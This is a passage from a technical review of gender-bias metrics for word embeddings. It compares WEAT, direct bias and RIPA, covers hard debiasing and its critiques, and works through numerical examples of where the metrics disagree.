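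| Target word | WEAT word score | Direct bias with the principal component | Direct bias with the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | +0.89 | 0 | 1 |

No word score can exceed 0.89 with these gender words. So the principal component gives the maximum score to a word that is neutral under WEAT and zero to the word that leans male as strongly as possible.

The second half of the example is more convincing than the first. The word at (0, 1) is √2 (1.41) from the first pair's female word and √10 (3.16) from its male word, and these distances are reversed for the second pair. Schröder and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe it as equally distant from the two members of each pair. It leans strongly female by one pair and equally strongly male by the other, so it is neutral only on average, and some researchers might reasonably want a measure to flag it.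 The word at (1, 0) leans male by both pairs, so a score of zero for it is wrong.

The failure depends on the vertical disagreement being larger than the horizontal agreement. If the vertical coordinates were 0.5 instead of 2, the squared projections would be 8 horizontally and 2 vertically, and the principal component would find the right axis. In an earlier draft from 2021, Schröder and colleagues call the case extreme, but warn that the direction is likely to be misleading whenever the words for one gender vary more among themselves than they differ from the words for the other. Rescaling the differences to length one would not help, because they are already equally long.

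The same draft proposes a score called SAME that replaces the principal component with an average. It rescales the gender words to length one, subtracts the mean female vector from the mean male vector, and averages the absolute cosines of the target words with this difference. *VERB* also covers this way of finding a direction, under the name 2-means. Averaging keeps the sign, so it needs no correction afterwards, but it requires every pair to be in the right order. A reversed pair would cancel part of the others but would not affect the principal component. If the pairs have little in common, the average is short and its direction depends mostly on noise.

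Schröder and colleagues also found the problem in a real model. They computed the difference for each of 25 gender pairs in BERT and compared it with the first component. The differences had little in common, and the component mostly reflected two outlying pairs. Without those two, it represented the rest better. BERT is a contextual model, so the result does not show that the component fails in static embeddings, where the evidence for one dominant direction is stronger. For either kind of model, they recommend computing the cosine between the component and each pair's own difference before relying on the component, which takes little computation. If most of those cosines are low, one direction may not be enough.

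### Removing the projection

Once there is a gender direction, removing a word's direct bias is a matter of subtraction. Bolukbasi and colleagues take away the part of the vector that lies along g and rescale what is left to length one:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

If the gender direction g is (1, 0), neutralising a word at (0.6, 0.8) removes its component along g, leaving (0, 0.8), and then rescales it to unit length, giving (0, 1). The word's projection on g is now zero. Neutralising applies to every word considered gender-neutral. A second step, equalising, adjusts pairs of gender words such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It gives both words the same vector except for their components along g, which become equal and opposite. After both steps, "babysit" is equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather".

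According to the 2021 draft by Schröder and colleagues, the failure of the principal component does not undermine this debiasing method, because the method also equalises word pairs. Even if g is the wrong direction, the two words in each equalised pair differ only along g. The neutral words have no component along g, so they are equally close to both words in the pair. In the example above, the method would do this by moving the gender words and leaving the strongly male word at (1, 0).

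Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the method, which they call hard debiasing, by automatically generating analogies for "she" and "he" and showing them to ten crowd workers. At least five of the ten saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the top 150 analogies before debiasing and in 6% afterwards. For the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to X", the original embedding gives "nurse" and the debiased one gives "physician". Scores on two word-similarity tests and one analogy test hardly changed, and the largest drop was 0.4 points.

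The result depends heavily on which words the method neutralises, since words like "queen" should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a classifier on their hand-checked list of 218 gendered words to extend it to 6,449 words in the full vocabulary of three million. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the longer list contained "wolf cub" and "au lait" but not "godfather". In their own test on Wikipedia vectors, debiasing with this list preserved 80.0% of the strongly gendered analogies that were stereotyped, which it should have removed, but only 16.5% of those that were appropriate, such as king and queen.

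"Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations" attributes the shortcomings of debiasing to the list that determines which words are debiased, rather than to subtracting the gender direction. The paper's alternative derives one direction from pairs such as "man" and "woman" and a second from stereotyped pairs such as "doctor" and "midwife". It neutralises a word only if the word projects more strongly on the second direction than on the first. This method preserved 94.9% of the gender-appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones.

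### What survives in the neighbours

Subtracting the projection changes a word's relation to "he" and "she" much more than its relation to other neutral words. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a cosine of −0.3 with g, and a cosine of 0.5 with each other. Removing g from both lowers their inner product by (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09, to 0.41. Each vector's length falls from 1 to √0.91, so their new cosine is 0.41/0.91, or about 0.45. The words are still almost as similar as before, although neither has any direct bias left.

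Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could affect the similarity of two neutral words, which they called indirect bias. They measured it as the share of the similarity that is lost when g is removed, which is 10% in the example. For "receptionist" and "softball" in the Google News vectors, it was 67%. After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations most closely associated with "softball" rather than "football", and "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved up. But this was one illustration, and they acknowledged that without a ground truth they could not easily judge how well the method reduced indirect bias.

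Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested it systematically on two debiased embeddings, the hard-debiased Google News vectors and GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe, by Zhao and colleagues, changes the training so that gender information collects in the last coordinate of each vector, where users can drop it. Gonen and Goldberg compared these embeddings with the original Google News vectors and with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text as GN-GloVe. They left out words that are gendered by definition and scored the rest by their projection on "he" minus "she" in the embeddings without debiasing.

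The first experiment used the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning words. A clustering algorithm sorted the debiased vectors of these 1,000 words into two groups without any information about gender. If debiasing had erased the words' original lean, the groups should have matched it for about half the words. They matched it for 92.5% of the words in the hard-debiased embedding and 85.6% in GN-GloVe.

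In the second experiment, Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 most gendered words and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict from a word's debiased vector whether it had leaned male or female before debiasing. The classifier correctly labeled 88.9% of the other 4,000 words in the hard-debiased embedding and 96.5% in GN-GloVe.

They also proposed a new way to measure bias, which looks at a word's neighbours. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it still sits near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In the form that Zhang and colleagues give it, with the sign reversed so that positive means male-leaning, the neighbourhood score is

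(number of male-leaning neighbours − number of female-leaning neighbours) / 100

for the 100 nearest neighbours in a list of gender-neutral words. A word with 62 male-leaning and 38 female-leaning neighbours scores +0.24. Each neighbour counts as male or female according to its own projection on a gender pair, and a neighbour that barely leans counts as much as one that leans strongly. For a debiased embedding those projections have to come from the original vectors, because the debiased ones are zero. The neighbourhood score therefore still depends on the gender direction that it is supposed to improve on.

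The table shows how much each result changed. The correlations are between a word's original projection and its male-leaning neighbours.

| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe, ordinary | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
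| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Gonen and Goldberg repeated the three WEAT gender tests on the debiased vectors, using first names instead of words such as "he" and "girl", which the debiasing had already dealt with. All three results remained significant in both embeddings. In the hard-debiased embedding, the p-values were 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for mathematics and arts, and 0.047 for science and arts. These p-values show that an association remains, but they don't measure how much of it debiasing removed.

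Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a good indicator of a word's bias but does not determine it, and that debiasing along it mostly hides the bias. They worry more about systems that learn from the vectors than about analogies. A program that screens résumés could learn to favour men through words that tend to appear in men's résumés, even if those words have no projection on "he" minus "she".

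### Two replies

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that removing projections can work under certain conditions, but they note that the guarantee covers only the pairs that define the direction. Removing the difference between "man" and "woman" does not necessarily remove the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman", which may point in another direction. Even for the ten original pairs, the guarantee requires removing every direction that their differences span, not just the first principal component. On this view, words still cluster by gender because a handful of pairs does not cover all of gender. The WEAT results fit this explanation, since only one of the ten pairs, "Mary" and "John", consists of names.

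In their 2021 draft, Schröder and colleagues accept that explanation as possible and add another. The groups might reflect differences unrelated to gender, such as type of occupation, that happen to coincide with stereotypes. The researchers therefore do not treat the experiments as evidence against cosine-based scores.

The words give this second reply some support. The most male-leaning words in the Google News vectors include "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", and the most female-leaning include "bra", "breastfeeding" and "petite". An algorithm that only separated sport from clothing and childbirth would recover much of the old division between male- and female-leaning words. Using only the words that lean most strongly makes this more likely. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing words on the same topic that lean in different directions, which Gonen and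 Goldberg did not do.

But the reply does not remove their practical worry. A résumé filter that penalises a topic because mostly women write about it discriminates in effect, whatever the reason for the topic's position in the embedding. Scattering the clusters completely would also be undesirable, since "nurse" and "caregiver" are close in meaning as well as in stereotype. Both replies support using direct bias to measure association with particular gender words, but neither is a reason to think that a direct bias of zero means there is no gender information.

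Johansson, in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, found that removing a concept by linear projection creates strong statistical dependencies in the data. Items then tend to lie near items with the opposite label, whereas the words Gonen and Goldberg studied stayed near words of their own group. An algorithm that looks for this reversed pattern can sometimes reconstruct the original labels.

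### Removing more than one component

If one direction does not cover all of gender, one can remove several. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi tried this in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (June 2026) on static vectors from GloVe, word2vec and FastText. They computed the principal components of the vector differences within gender pairs, removed them one after another, and measured direct bias and WEAT at each stage. In a second experiment they removed each component on its own.

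The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance in the differences, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%. Ten components would account for all the variance in ten pairs, so the list must have been longer than the ten-pair list from 2016. The first component clearly dominates, but it leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

Removing the first component reduced direct bias to nearly zero in all three embeddings. Removing further components changed it very little, as did removing only a later component. WEAT fell more slowly and less consistently, sometimes rising again as more components were removed, and its pattern differed between embeddings. No single component had a strong effect on it. Kresin and colleagues plot both measures on a normalised scale, so their results show the shape of the changes but not their absolute size.

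They interpret this as evidence that direct bias lies in one dimension while the associations that WEAT detects spread over many. The finding about direct bias is weaker than it looks, because if the gender direction used for measuring is the component they removed, direct bias has to be zero afterwards, whatever the embedding contains. They do not say how they chose the direction for measuring. They also assume that the pair differences average to zero, although differences that all run from one gender to the other should not. If their software subtracted the average to make this true, the first component may describe how the pairs vary rather than what they share, as in the example with (2, 1) and (2, −1).

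WEAT is more informative, because the procedure does not force it to take a particular value. Its word scores depend on the whole difference between the male and female words, including the parts at right angles to the first component. Cosines also divide by vector length, and removing a component shortens some vectors more than others. What remains of an association can grow relative to vector length, so WEAT could rise after a removal. A debiased embedding can therefore count as less biased than the original on one score but not on another.

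Each removal also distorts the embedding. Kresin and colleagues measured how far the vectors moved and how many of each word's nearest neighbours stayed the same. The vectors moved further with each component removed, and the neighbourhoods became less stable overall. They found no number of components that was best for every embedding and every measure.

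## RIPA and its link to word counts

WEAT and direct bias are hard to translate into statements about text. If "nurse" has a cosine of −0.3 with the gender direction, a researcher can't tell from that number how much more often "nurse" appears near "she" than near "he". Ethayarajh and colleagues designed the relational inner product association (RIPA) in 2019 to make this translation possible. Under certain assumptions, the RIPA of a word in an SGNS embedding is a constant times a log ratio of co-occurrence probabilities. A researcher can then calculate a word's expected score from the text alone and compare it with the score in the embedding.

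### Definition

For a gender pair with male word x and female word y, the score of a target word w is

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

With several word pairs, the first principal component of their differences replaces the single scaled difference. RIPA is then w · g, where g is the same kind of gender direction as in direct bias. A positive score means that the word leans male, provided that the male word comes first in each pair and the researcher has set the component's sign to match.

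Unlike direct bias, RIPA scales only the gender direction g to length one and keeps the word vector at its trained length. If g is (1, 0), the word vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (1.8, 2.4) both have a cosine of 0.6 with g, but their RIPA scores are 0.6 and 1.8.

Ethayarajh and colleagues keep each word vector's length because the embedding's fit to the co-occurrence counts depends on it. Halving the length of "nurse" would halve all of its inner products with context vectors, and they would no longer match the counts. Rescaling every vector to length one changes the inner products by a different factor for each word, so the table of co-occurrence statistics behind the embedding can't be recovered from the rescaled vectors.

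RIPA scales the gender direction to unit length because some gender pairs lie further apart than others. Without scaling, a greater distance between the pair would increase the magnitude of every target word's score. With scaling, the RIPA of a word always lies between −|w| and |w|, whichever pair defines the direction.

### The debiasing theorem

RIPA grew out of a theorem about removing projections. In that theorem, a word is again unbiased with respect to a word pair if its entries for the two words are equal in the matrix that the embedding model factorizes.

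The theorem concerns a set of gender pairs and the span of their differences, meaning every vector that can be built by adding up multiples of those differences. It states that if we subtract from each word vector outside the pairs its projection on that span, the table computed from the new word vectors and the old context vectors is unbiased for every pair in the set.

The proof is short. Write x_c and y_c for the context vectors of the gender words. If the embedding reproduces its table exactly, the difference between the two entries for w is

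w · x_c − w · y_c = w · (x_c − y_c)

Now assume that every context vector is the same multiple λ of the corresponding word vector, so that x_c = λx and y_c = λy. The difference becomes

λ w · (x − y)

After the subtraction, w is at right angles to x − y, so this is zero and the two entries are equal.

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to training on text that is unbiased for those pairs, which goes a little further than the proof. The subtraction changes the word vector of "nurse" but not its context vector. The entries with "nurse" as the word and "he" or "she" as the context become equal, while the entries with "he" or "she" as the word and "nurse" as the context still differ as before. In a table built from real text with a symmetrical window, swapping the word and the context does not change the value. Subtracting the projection from the context vectors of neutral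 words as well would restore this symmetry, but it would not prove that any text could have produced the resulting table.

Under the two assumptions, the theorem implies that a word's RIPA for a single pair is zero exactly when the word is unbiased for that pair. With several pairs, a word can have zero RIPA and still be biased for some of them, because RIPA uses only one direction in the span of their difference vectors.

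### From an inner product to a log ratio

The link to word counts uses the same two assumptions. First replace the gender words' vectors in the numerator with their context vectors:

w · (x − y) = (1/λ) w · (x_c − y_c)

SGNS makes each inner product of a word and a context vector equal to PMI minus log k. The two log k terms cancel:

= (1/λ) [PMI(w, x) − PMI(w, y)]

PMI(w, x) is the log of p(w|x)/p(w), where p(w|x) is the probability that a word found near x is w. The overall frequency p(w) appears in both terms and cancels too:

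= (1/λ) log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)]

The denominator is the distance between the two gender words. Its square can be treated in the same way:

|x − y|² = (1/λ) (x − y) · (x_c − y_c)

= (1/λ) [PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) − 2 PMI(x, y)]

= (1/λ) [log p(x|x) p(y|y) − log p(x|y) p(y|x)]

The first logarithm depends on the probability that each gender word occurs near another occurrence of itself. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, assume that this probability is the same for all the words involved. If it is ρ, the first logarithm is a constant, α = 2 log ρ. The second logarithm depends on how often the two gender words occur near each other. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst call this second logarithm the co-occurrence shifted PMI, or csPMI, and define it equivalently as PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y).

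Putting the two parts together gives

RIPA(w) = [1 / √(λ(α − csPMI(x, y)))] × log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)]

The factor in square brackets does not depend on the target word, so for a given pair, RIPA ranks words by how much more likely they are to appear near "he" than near "she". The factor is smaller when the two gender words rarely occur together, because their vectors are then further apart.

The size of the factor can be estimated from word pairs in Wikipedia. Ethayarajh and colleagues found a mean csPMI of −11.2 there for the "family" pairs in a standard set of analogies, such as "brother" and "sister". With λ = 1 and α = −1, the values used in the 2019 experiment, the factor is 1/√10.2, or about 0.31. In the invented example where "nurse" was four times as likely near "she" as near "he", the log ratio is −1.39, so the RIPA would be −0.43. The factor varies little, from 0.29 to 0.34 within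 one standard deviation of the mean csPMI. If two such pairs give very different RIPAs for a word, the difference is therefore more likely to come from the log ratios than from the factor.

The link would be even simpler if the direction were not scaled, because w · (x − y) is the log ratio divided by λ. Scaling makes scores from different pairs comparable in size, but it adds a factor that has to be estimated for each pair.

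### Why GloVe is harder to interpret

GloVe fits log counts instead of PMI, and it has an adjustable term for each word. Following the same steps, the numerator for GloVe is

(1/λ) [log (count of w near x / count of w near y) − b_x + b_y]

The target word's term cancels, but the gender words' terms, b_x and b_y, remain. Their values matter a great deal for pronouns. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) counted 11.8 million uses of "he" in the English Wikipedia and 3.5 million of "she". A word with no gender association would therefore occur near "he" 3.4 times as often as near "she", which adds 1.21 to the log ratio of counts. If b_x exceeds b_y by exactly 1.21, the difference between them cancels this addition, and GloVe's RIPA has the same form as SGNS's.

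Ethayarajh and colleagues cite a conjecture that the learned terms come close to the log counts of their words in practice. If they don't, every target word's score is off by the same amount. The ranking of words doesn't change, but a score of zero no longer means that a word is equally likely to appear near either pronoun.

### Text against embedding

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained SGNS vectors on Wikipedia to find out how much of an embedding's gender association comes from the text. They took their gender pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of ten. For each target word, they computed RIPA with every pair separately and averaged the results, instead of using the principal component in their definition. They also used the log ratio and the factor above to calculate the score expected from the counts, and averaged it over the pairs.

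They sorted the target words into three groups. The stereotyped words and the words gendered by definition came from Bolukbasi and colleagues' lists of biased and appropriate analogies. The neutral words were a random sample of words that occur at least 10,000 times and are in neither of the other groups. The table gives the mean absolute scores.

| Group | Number of words | Score implied by the text | Score in the embedding | Embedding divided by text |
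|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.95 |
| Stereotyped | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 | 1.78 |
| Gendered by definition | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 | 2.26 |

The change in gender association from the text to the embeddings is not statistically significant for neutral words (p = 0.84), but it is for words that are stereotyped or gendered by definition (p < 0.001). The paper concludes that SGNS leaves most of the vocabulary as gendered as it was in the text, but amplifies the association for those two groups.

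The individual words are less tidy than the averages.

| Word | Group | Text | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | Stereotyped | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | Stereotyped | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | Stereotyped | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | Stereotyped | −0.063 | +0.162 |
| queen | By definition | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| king | By definition | +0.058 | +0.200 |
| hormonal | Neutral | −0.326 | −0.551 |
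| ballpark | Neutral | +0.254 | +0.050 |

"Nurse" fits the conclusion well, with a score more than five times as large in the embedding as in the text. "Doctor" doesn't fit, because it leans female in the text and the embedding weakens that lean. The lean may be because writers tend to mention a doctor's gender when the doctor is a woman. "Architect" goes from slightly female in the text to male in the embedding, but because the comparison uses absolute values, this reversal counts as an amplification of 0.099.

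The neutral group also contains large changes in both directions that cancel out in the average. A random word can still have gender associations. For example, "hormonal" leans more female in the text than "nurse".

### The explanation from shared contexts

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to what they call second-order similarity, where two words end up close together because they occur near the same other words, as "Toronto" and "Melbourne" do, rather than near each other. An embedding with a few hundred dimensions cannot reproduce every count exactly, so words that share contexts can end up closer together than their own co-occurrences justify. "King" would then be closer to "man" than the PMI of the two words implies.

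SGNS responds to shared contexts. In *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019) built artificial data in which the target words never occurred together. The targets shared context words in the first group. In the second, they had different context words, but those words had contexts in common. The third group had neither kind of overlap. The average cosine distance between SGNS vectors was 0.11 in the first group, 0.00 in the second and 0.79 in the third. Vectors made directly from PMI values, with negative values set to zero, gave 0.51, 1.0 and 1.0, so they did not distinguish the second group from the third. Despite the paper's title, the first group, not the second, matches what Ethayarajh and colleagues mean by second-order similarity.

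Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) also provide some evidence about "nurse" itself in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*. They used skip-gram vectors from Wikipedia to find the context words that contribute most to the similarity of "nurse" with female words. These were "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina". For male words, they included "enlisted", "surgeon" and "sergeant". A good deal of the word's gender lean therefore comes through other occupations, as the explanation predicts.

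But another result in the same paper seems to show the opposite. When Rekabsaz and colleagues compared the WEAT word score with a score based on direct co-occurrence, the direct score showed the stronger female lean, especially for "nurse" and "housekeeper". In the RIPA experiment, those two words have much weaker scores in the text than in the embedding.

The two results do not strictly contradict each other. Rekabsaz and colleagues estimated direct co-occurrence from the trained word and context vectors, so their figures already include any smoothing by the model. They also stretched both scores to a common range before comparing them, and a different rescaling method could change which looks larger. Showing that shared contexts enlarge a gender association still requires a common scale, and the RIPA experiment has its own difficulty with scaling.

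### What the constants do to the comparison

The scores implied by the text depend on λ and α, and Ethayarajh and colleagues did not measure either independently. They set λ to 1 because they expected it to be close to 1 in practice. They then chose α = −1 because it made the formula for the distance between gender words best match the actual distances in the embedding.

Taken literally, α = −1 is impossible, because it means that ρ is e^(−0.5), or 0.61, so 61% of the words found near "he" would have to be "he". The fitted α must be compensating for another error in the formula.

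Fitting α keeps the denominator realistic because it ties the formula to measured distances, but the result still depends on λ. The score implied by the text is the log ratio divided by λ and by the distance, so if λ were 0.5 and α were fitted again, every text score would double. The stereotyped words would go from 0.253 to 0.506, which is more than their 0.450 in the embedding, so training would have slightly weakened their association instead of amplifying it. Training would have roughly halved the neutral words' association, from 0.250 in the text to 0.119 in the embedding. A smaller λ is plausible. If the csPMI of −11.2 is typical of the gender pairs, λ = 0.5 goes with an α of about −6.1 and a ρ of about 5%, which is much easier to believe than 61%.

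The comparison between word groups is more reliable, because changing λ multiplies all the text scores by the same number. The ratio of embedding score to text score therefore stays about 1.9 times as high for stereotyped words as for neutral words, and 2.4 times as high for words gendered by definition. The experiment is good evidence that SGNS strengthens some gender associations relative to others, but weak evidence that the embedding is more gendered than the text in absolute terms or that SGNS leaves the gender associations of neutral words unchanged.

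The text score also depends on how the researcher combines the gender words. With a factor of 0.31, the published text score of −0.190 for "nurse" would mean that the word is about 1.8 times as likely near a female word as near its male counterpart. *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) calculates the same kind of ratio directly from Wikipedia counts and gets 3.7. It pools a list of eight words for each gender, so the most frequent words dominate. In the 2021 Wikipedia, "she" and "her" account for 86% of the occurrences of the words on the female list. The RIPA experiment instead gives "Mary" and "John" the same weight as "she" and "he". Neither choice is wrong, so the text has no single association value that an embedding either preserves or amplifies.

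### Are context vectors proportional to word vectors?

The derivation and the theorem both require context vectors to be a positive multiple, λ, of word vectors. In support of λ ≈ 1, Ethayarajh and colleagues cite Mimno and Thompson's *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, but its findings fit the assumption badly. In its SGNS embedding, the word vectors all lay in a narrow cone and the context vectors pointed in almost the opposite direction. For GloVe, the two sets of vectors were nearly identical. The assumption therefore looks more plausible for GloVe than for SGNS, even though RIPA is supposed to be easier to interpret for SGNS.

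This may be less of a problem than it seems, because the derivation only uses differences between gender words. Suppose one coordinate is 2 in every word vector and −2 in every context vector, and the other coordinates match. Word and context vectors then point away from each other, as Mimno and Thompson found, and the constant coordinate lowers every inner product between them by 4. But it cancels in x − y and in x_c − y_c, so the two differences are still equal. The derivation needs only the weaker condition that x_c − y_c is a positive multiple of x − y.

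RIPA's link to word counts can fail if context vectors are reflections of word vectors. In *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions*, Assylbekov and Takhanov (2019) argue from a probabilistic model of text that each context vector is the word vector with the signs of about half its coordinates reversed. For example, in two dimensions, suppose the difference between the gender words' vectors is (1, 1) and the difference between their context vectors is (1, −1). A target word at (1, 1) has an inner product of zero with the context difference, so it is equally associated with both gender words in the text. Its RIPA is still 1.41, the maximum for a vector of that length.

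In the 2018 paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues exclude reflections by assumption. They call their conditions idealised and argue that the theory can have explanatory value even if the conditions don't hold exactly. Assylbekov and Takhanov assume in their model that word vectors spread evenly in all directions, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow cone. Computing the cosine between x − y and x_c − y_c for the gender pairs would settle the question for any particular embedding, but this requires the context vectors, which most people delete after training.

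### When reconstruction is imperfect

If the inner products of w with x_c and y_c differ from their targets by e_x and e_y, RIPA is off by (e_x − e_y) / (λ|x − y|). These errors also limit the debiasing theorem, because entries that are equal in the reconstructed table may not be equal in the real one.

Ethayarajh and colleagues measured these errors for random word pairs in Wikipedia and found that they were roughly normally distributed around zero, with less variance for more frequent pairs. Analogies between countries and capitals, which had a median of 3,436.5 co-occurrences per pair, were solved correctly 95.4% of the time, compared with 9.2% for countries and currencies, which had a median of 19. The currency pairs also differ in other ways, so frequency may not explain the whole gap, but a RIPA score for a word that seldom appears near "he" or "she" warrants similar caution.

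The formula for the denominator is also approximate. It predicts that squared distance rises linearly as csPMI falls, but across random word pairs in Wikipedia the correlation was 0.50, so csPMI accounts for about a quarter of the variation in squared distance. This affects the score implied by the text, and therefore its comparison with RIPA, but not RIPA itself, which uses the actual distance between the gender words.

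Ethayarajh and colleagues treat the text and embedding scores as equal under perfect reconstruction, but equality also requires proportional context vectors and the right constants. A gap between the scores could come from a failure of any of these three conditions, so it does not cleanly measure what training adds.

### Why there is no significance test

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend leaving a p-value out of RIPA. They argue that whether an association is due to chance depends on how many co-occurrences it is based on, and the vectors don't contain that number. They consider WEAT's p-value "disingenuous" because it ignores those counts.

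RIPA does not reflect how much data a score is based on. In the invented example, "nurse" co-occurs 40 times with "she" and 20 times with "he". In a text a tenth of the size, with 4 and 2 co-occurrences, "nurse" would still be four times as likely near "she" as near "he". A perfectly fitted embedding would give "nurse" the same RIPA in both cases, although six co-occurrences are very weak evidence.

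A researcher who has the text can test the log ratio directly. Valentini and colleagues showed in 2021 that its standard error is approximately

√(1/count of w with female words + 1/count of w with male words)

For 40 and 20 co-occurrences, the standard error is 0.27 and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 2.3 to 6.8, so the female lean is clear. For 4 and 2, the standard error is 0.87 and the interval runs from 0.7 to 22, so "nurse" could lean male. The formula treats co-occurrences as independent, so it understates the standard error when many come from a few long articles.

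In their test on occupations, most of the log ratios differed significantly from zero. When they ran a permutation test on SGNS scores, shuffling the eight male and eight female words, only the two most female-leaning occupations were significant. They attribute this to the short word lists. However, a significant log ratio establishes an association in the text and cannot show that a particular embedding represents it correctly.

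### Words that pair naturally

WEAT compares two lists without pairing their words, whereas RIPA requires matched pairs. For gender, pairing is usually easy, as "he" goes with "she" and "father" with "mother". First names are a problem because nothing makes "Mary" the counterpart of "John" rather than of "Paul". For lists such as science and arts, there is no sensible way to choose a counterpart for "NASA".

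Pairing the same gender words differently can completely change a target word's RIPA. In Schröder and colleagues' example of a misleading principal component, the pair differences are (2, −4) and (2, 4), so the component is vertical. Swapping the two female words makes both differences (2, 0), so the component is horizontal. The RIPA of a target word at (1, 0) then rises from 0 to its maximum of 1.

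In *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, George, Chew and Needell (2023) tested for stereotypes that link two sets of neutral words, such as the association of "engineer" with "handsome" rather than "sentimental". They used WEAT rather than RIPA because the words have no natural partners and the choice of pairing could change the RIPA scores significantly.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the choice of word pair hardly matters as long as the pairs form good analogies with one another, because the log ratio and the csPMI are then the same for every pair. Later tests have examined this claim, which does not apply when words are paired arbitrarily.

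The WEFE software package matches the two word lists by position, scales each difference to length one and averages the resulting scores, instead of computing a principal component. In the example above, this would give the target word at (1, 0) a score of 1 with one pairing and 0.45 with the other. The package's documentation warns that scores vary a lot between pairs and recommends using a single pair, but its demonstration uses two lists of eight gender words. With the sign reversed so that negative scores lean female, "marriage" averages −0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.31 across pairs, and "family" averages −0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.21.

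In WEFE version 0.3.0, the code for the *Relational Inner Product Association Test* skips the last pair on the list. Anyone following the advice to use a single pair therefore gets no valid score, because the code has nothing left to average.

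## Where the three rules coincide and where they part

All three rules start from a target word's inner products with male and female words. They differ in which vector lengths they divide by, and this difference alone can make the same word lean male under one rule and female under another.

### One notation for the three rules

Let w be the vector of a target word, m the vector of a male word and f the vector of its female counterpart, all at the lengths they had after training. For this one gender pair, the scores are

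WEAT word score = w · m / (|w| |m|) − w · f / (|w| |f|)

cosine with the gender direction = w · (m − f) / (|w| |m − f|)

RIPA = w · (m − f) / |m − f|

Direct bias is the average absolute value of the cosine in the middle line, if the exponent c is 1.

WEAT divides each gender word's vector by its length and then subtracts. The other two rules subtract first and then divide by the length of the difference. Du and colleagues describe this as RIPA normalising at the level of the pair instead of the word. RIPA is the only rule that doesn't divide by the length of the target word's vector, |w|. If both use the same gender direction, RIPA equals |w| times the target word's cosine with that direction, so the two scores always have the same sign.

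"Projection" can mean either the dot product or the cosine. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) describes a word's gender bias as its projection w · g, and adds that dividing by both lengths gives the cosine. A reader who finds "projection" in a paper has to check whether the target word vectors had length one.

The formula for direct bias is also easy to misapply. Bolukbasi and colleagues first rescale every vector to length one, so their m and f are equally long, but the formula itself divides only by |w| and |m − f|. Applying it to vectors at their trained lengths gives a different gender direction, because the longer of m and f has more influence on the difference.

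### A worked example

Suppose "he" is (4, 3), with length 5, and "she" is (0, 3), with length 3. Their difference is (4, 0), so the gender direction is (1, 0). Three target words P, Q and R then get these scores:

| Score | P = (0, 1) | Q = (1, 1) | R = (3, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT word score | −0.40 | +0.28 | −0.13 |
| Cosine with "he" minus "she" | 0 | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| RIPA | 0 | +1 | +3 |

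WEAT scores R as female-leaning, but RIPA scores it as the most male of the three words. The cosine with the difference ranks Q as the most male and R second.

The inner product of R is 39 with "he" and 27 with "she". RIPA subtracts 27 from 39 and divides by 4, the length of the difference between the "he" and "she" vectors, which gives 3. WEAT first divides each inner product by the length of its gender word, 5 for "he" and 3 for "she". This gives 7.8 and 9, so R now leans toward "she". WEAT then divides both by 9.49, the length of R, which gives cosines of 0.82 and 0.95 and a word score of −0.13.

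The rules disagree about which words are neutral. WEAT scores a word zero if it makes the same angle with "he" as with "she", as (1, 2) does. The other two score a word zero if it is at right angles to the difference between "he" and "she", as (0, 1) is. Any word that points between these two directions, such as R, which points the same way as (1, 3), gets one sign from WEAT and the opposite sign from the other two.

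For a single pair, some algebra shows exactly how WEAT departs from the cosine with the difference:

WEAT word score = (|m − f| / |m|) cos(w, m − f) − (1 − |f| / |m|) cos(w, f)

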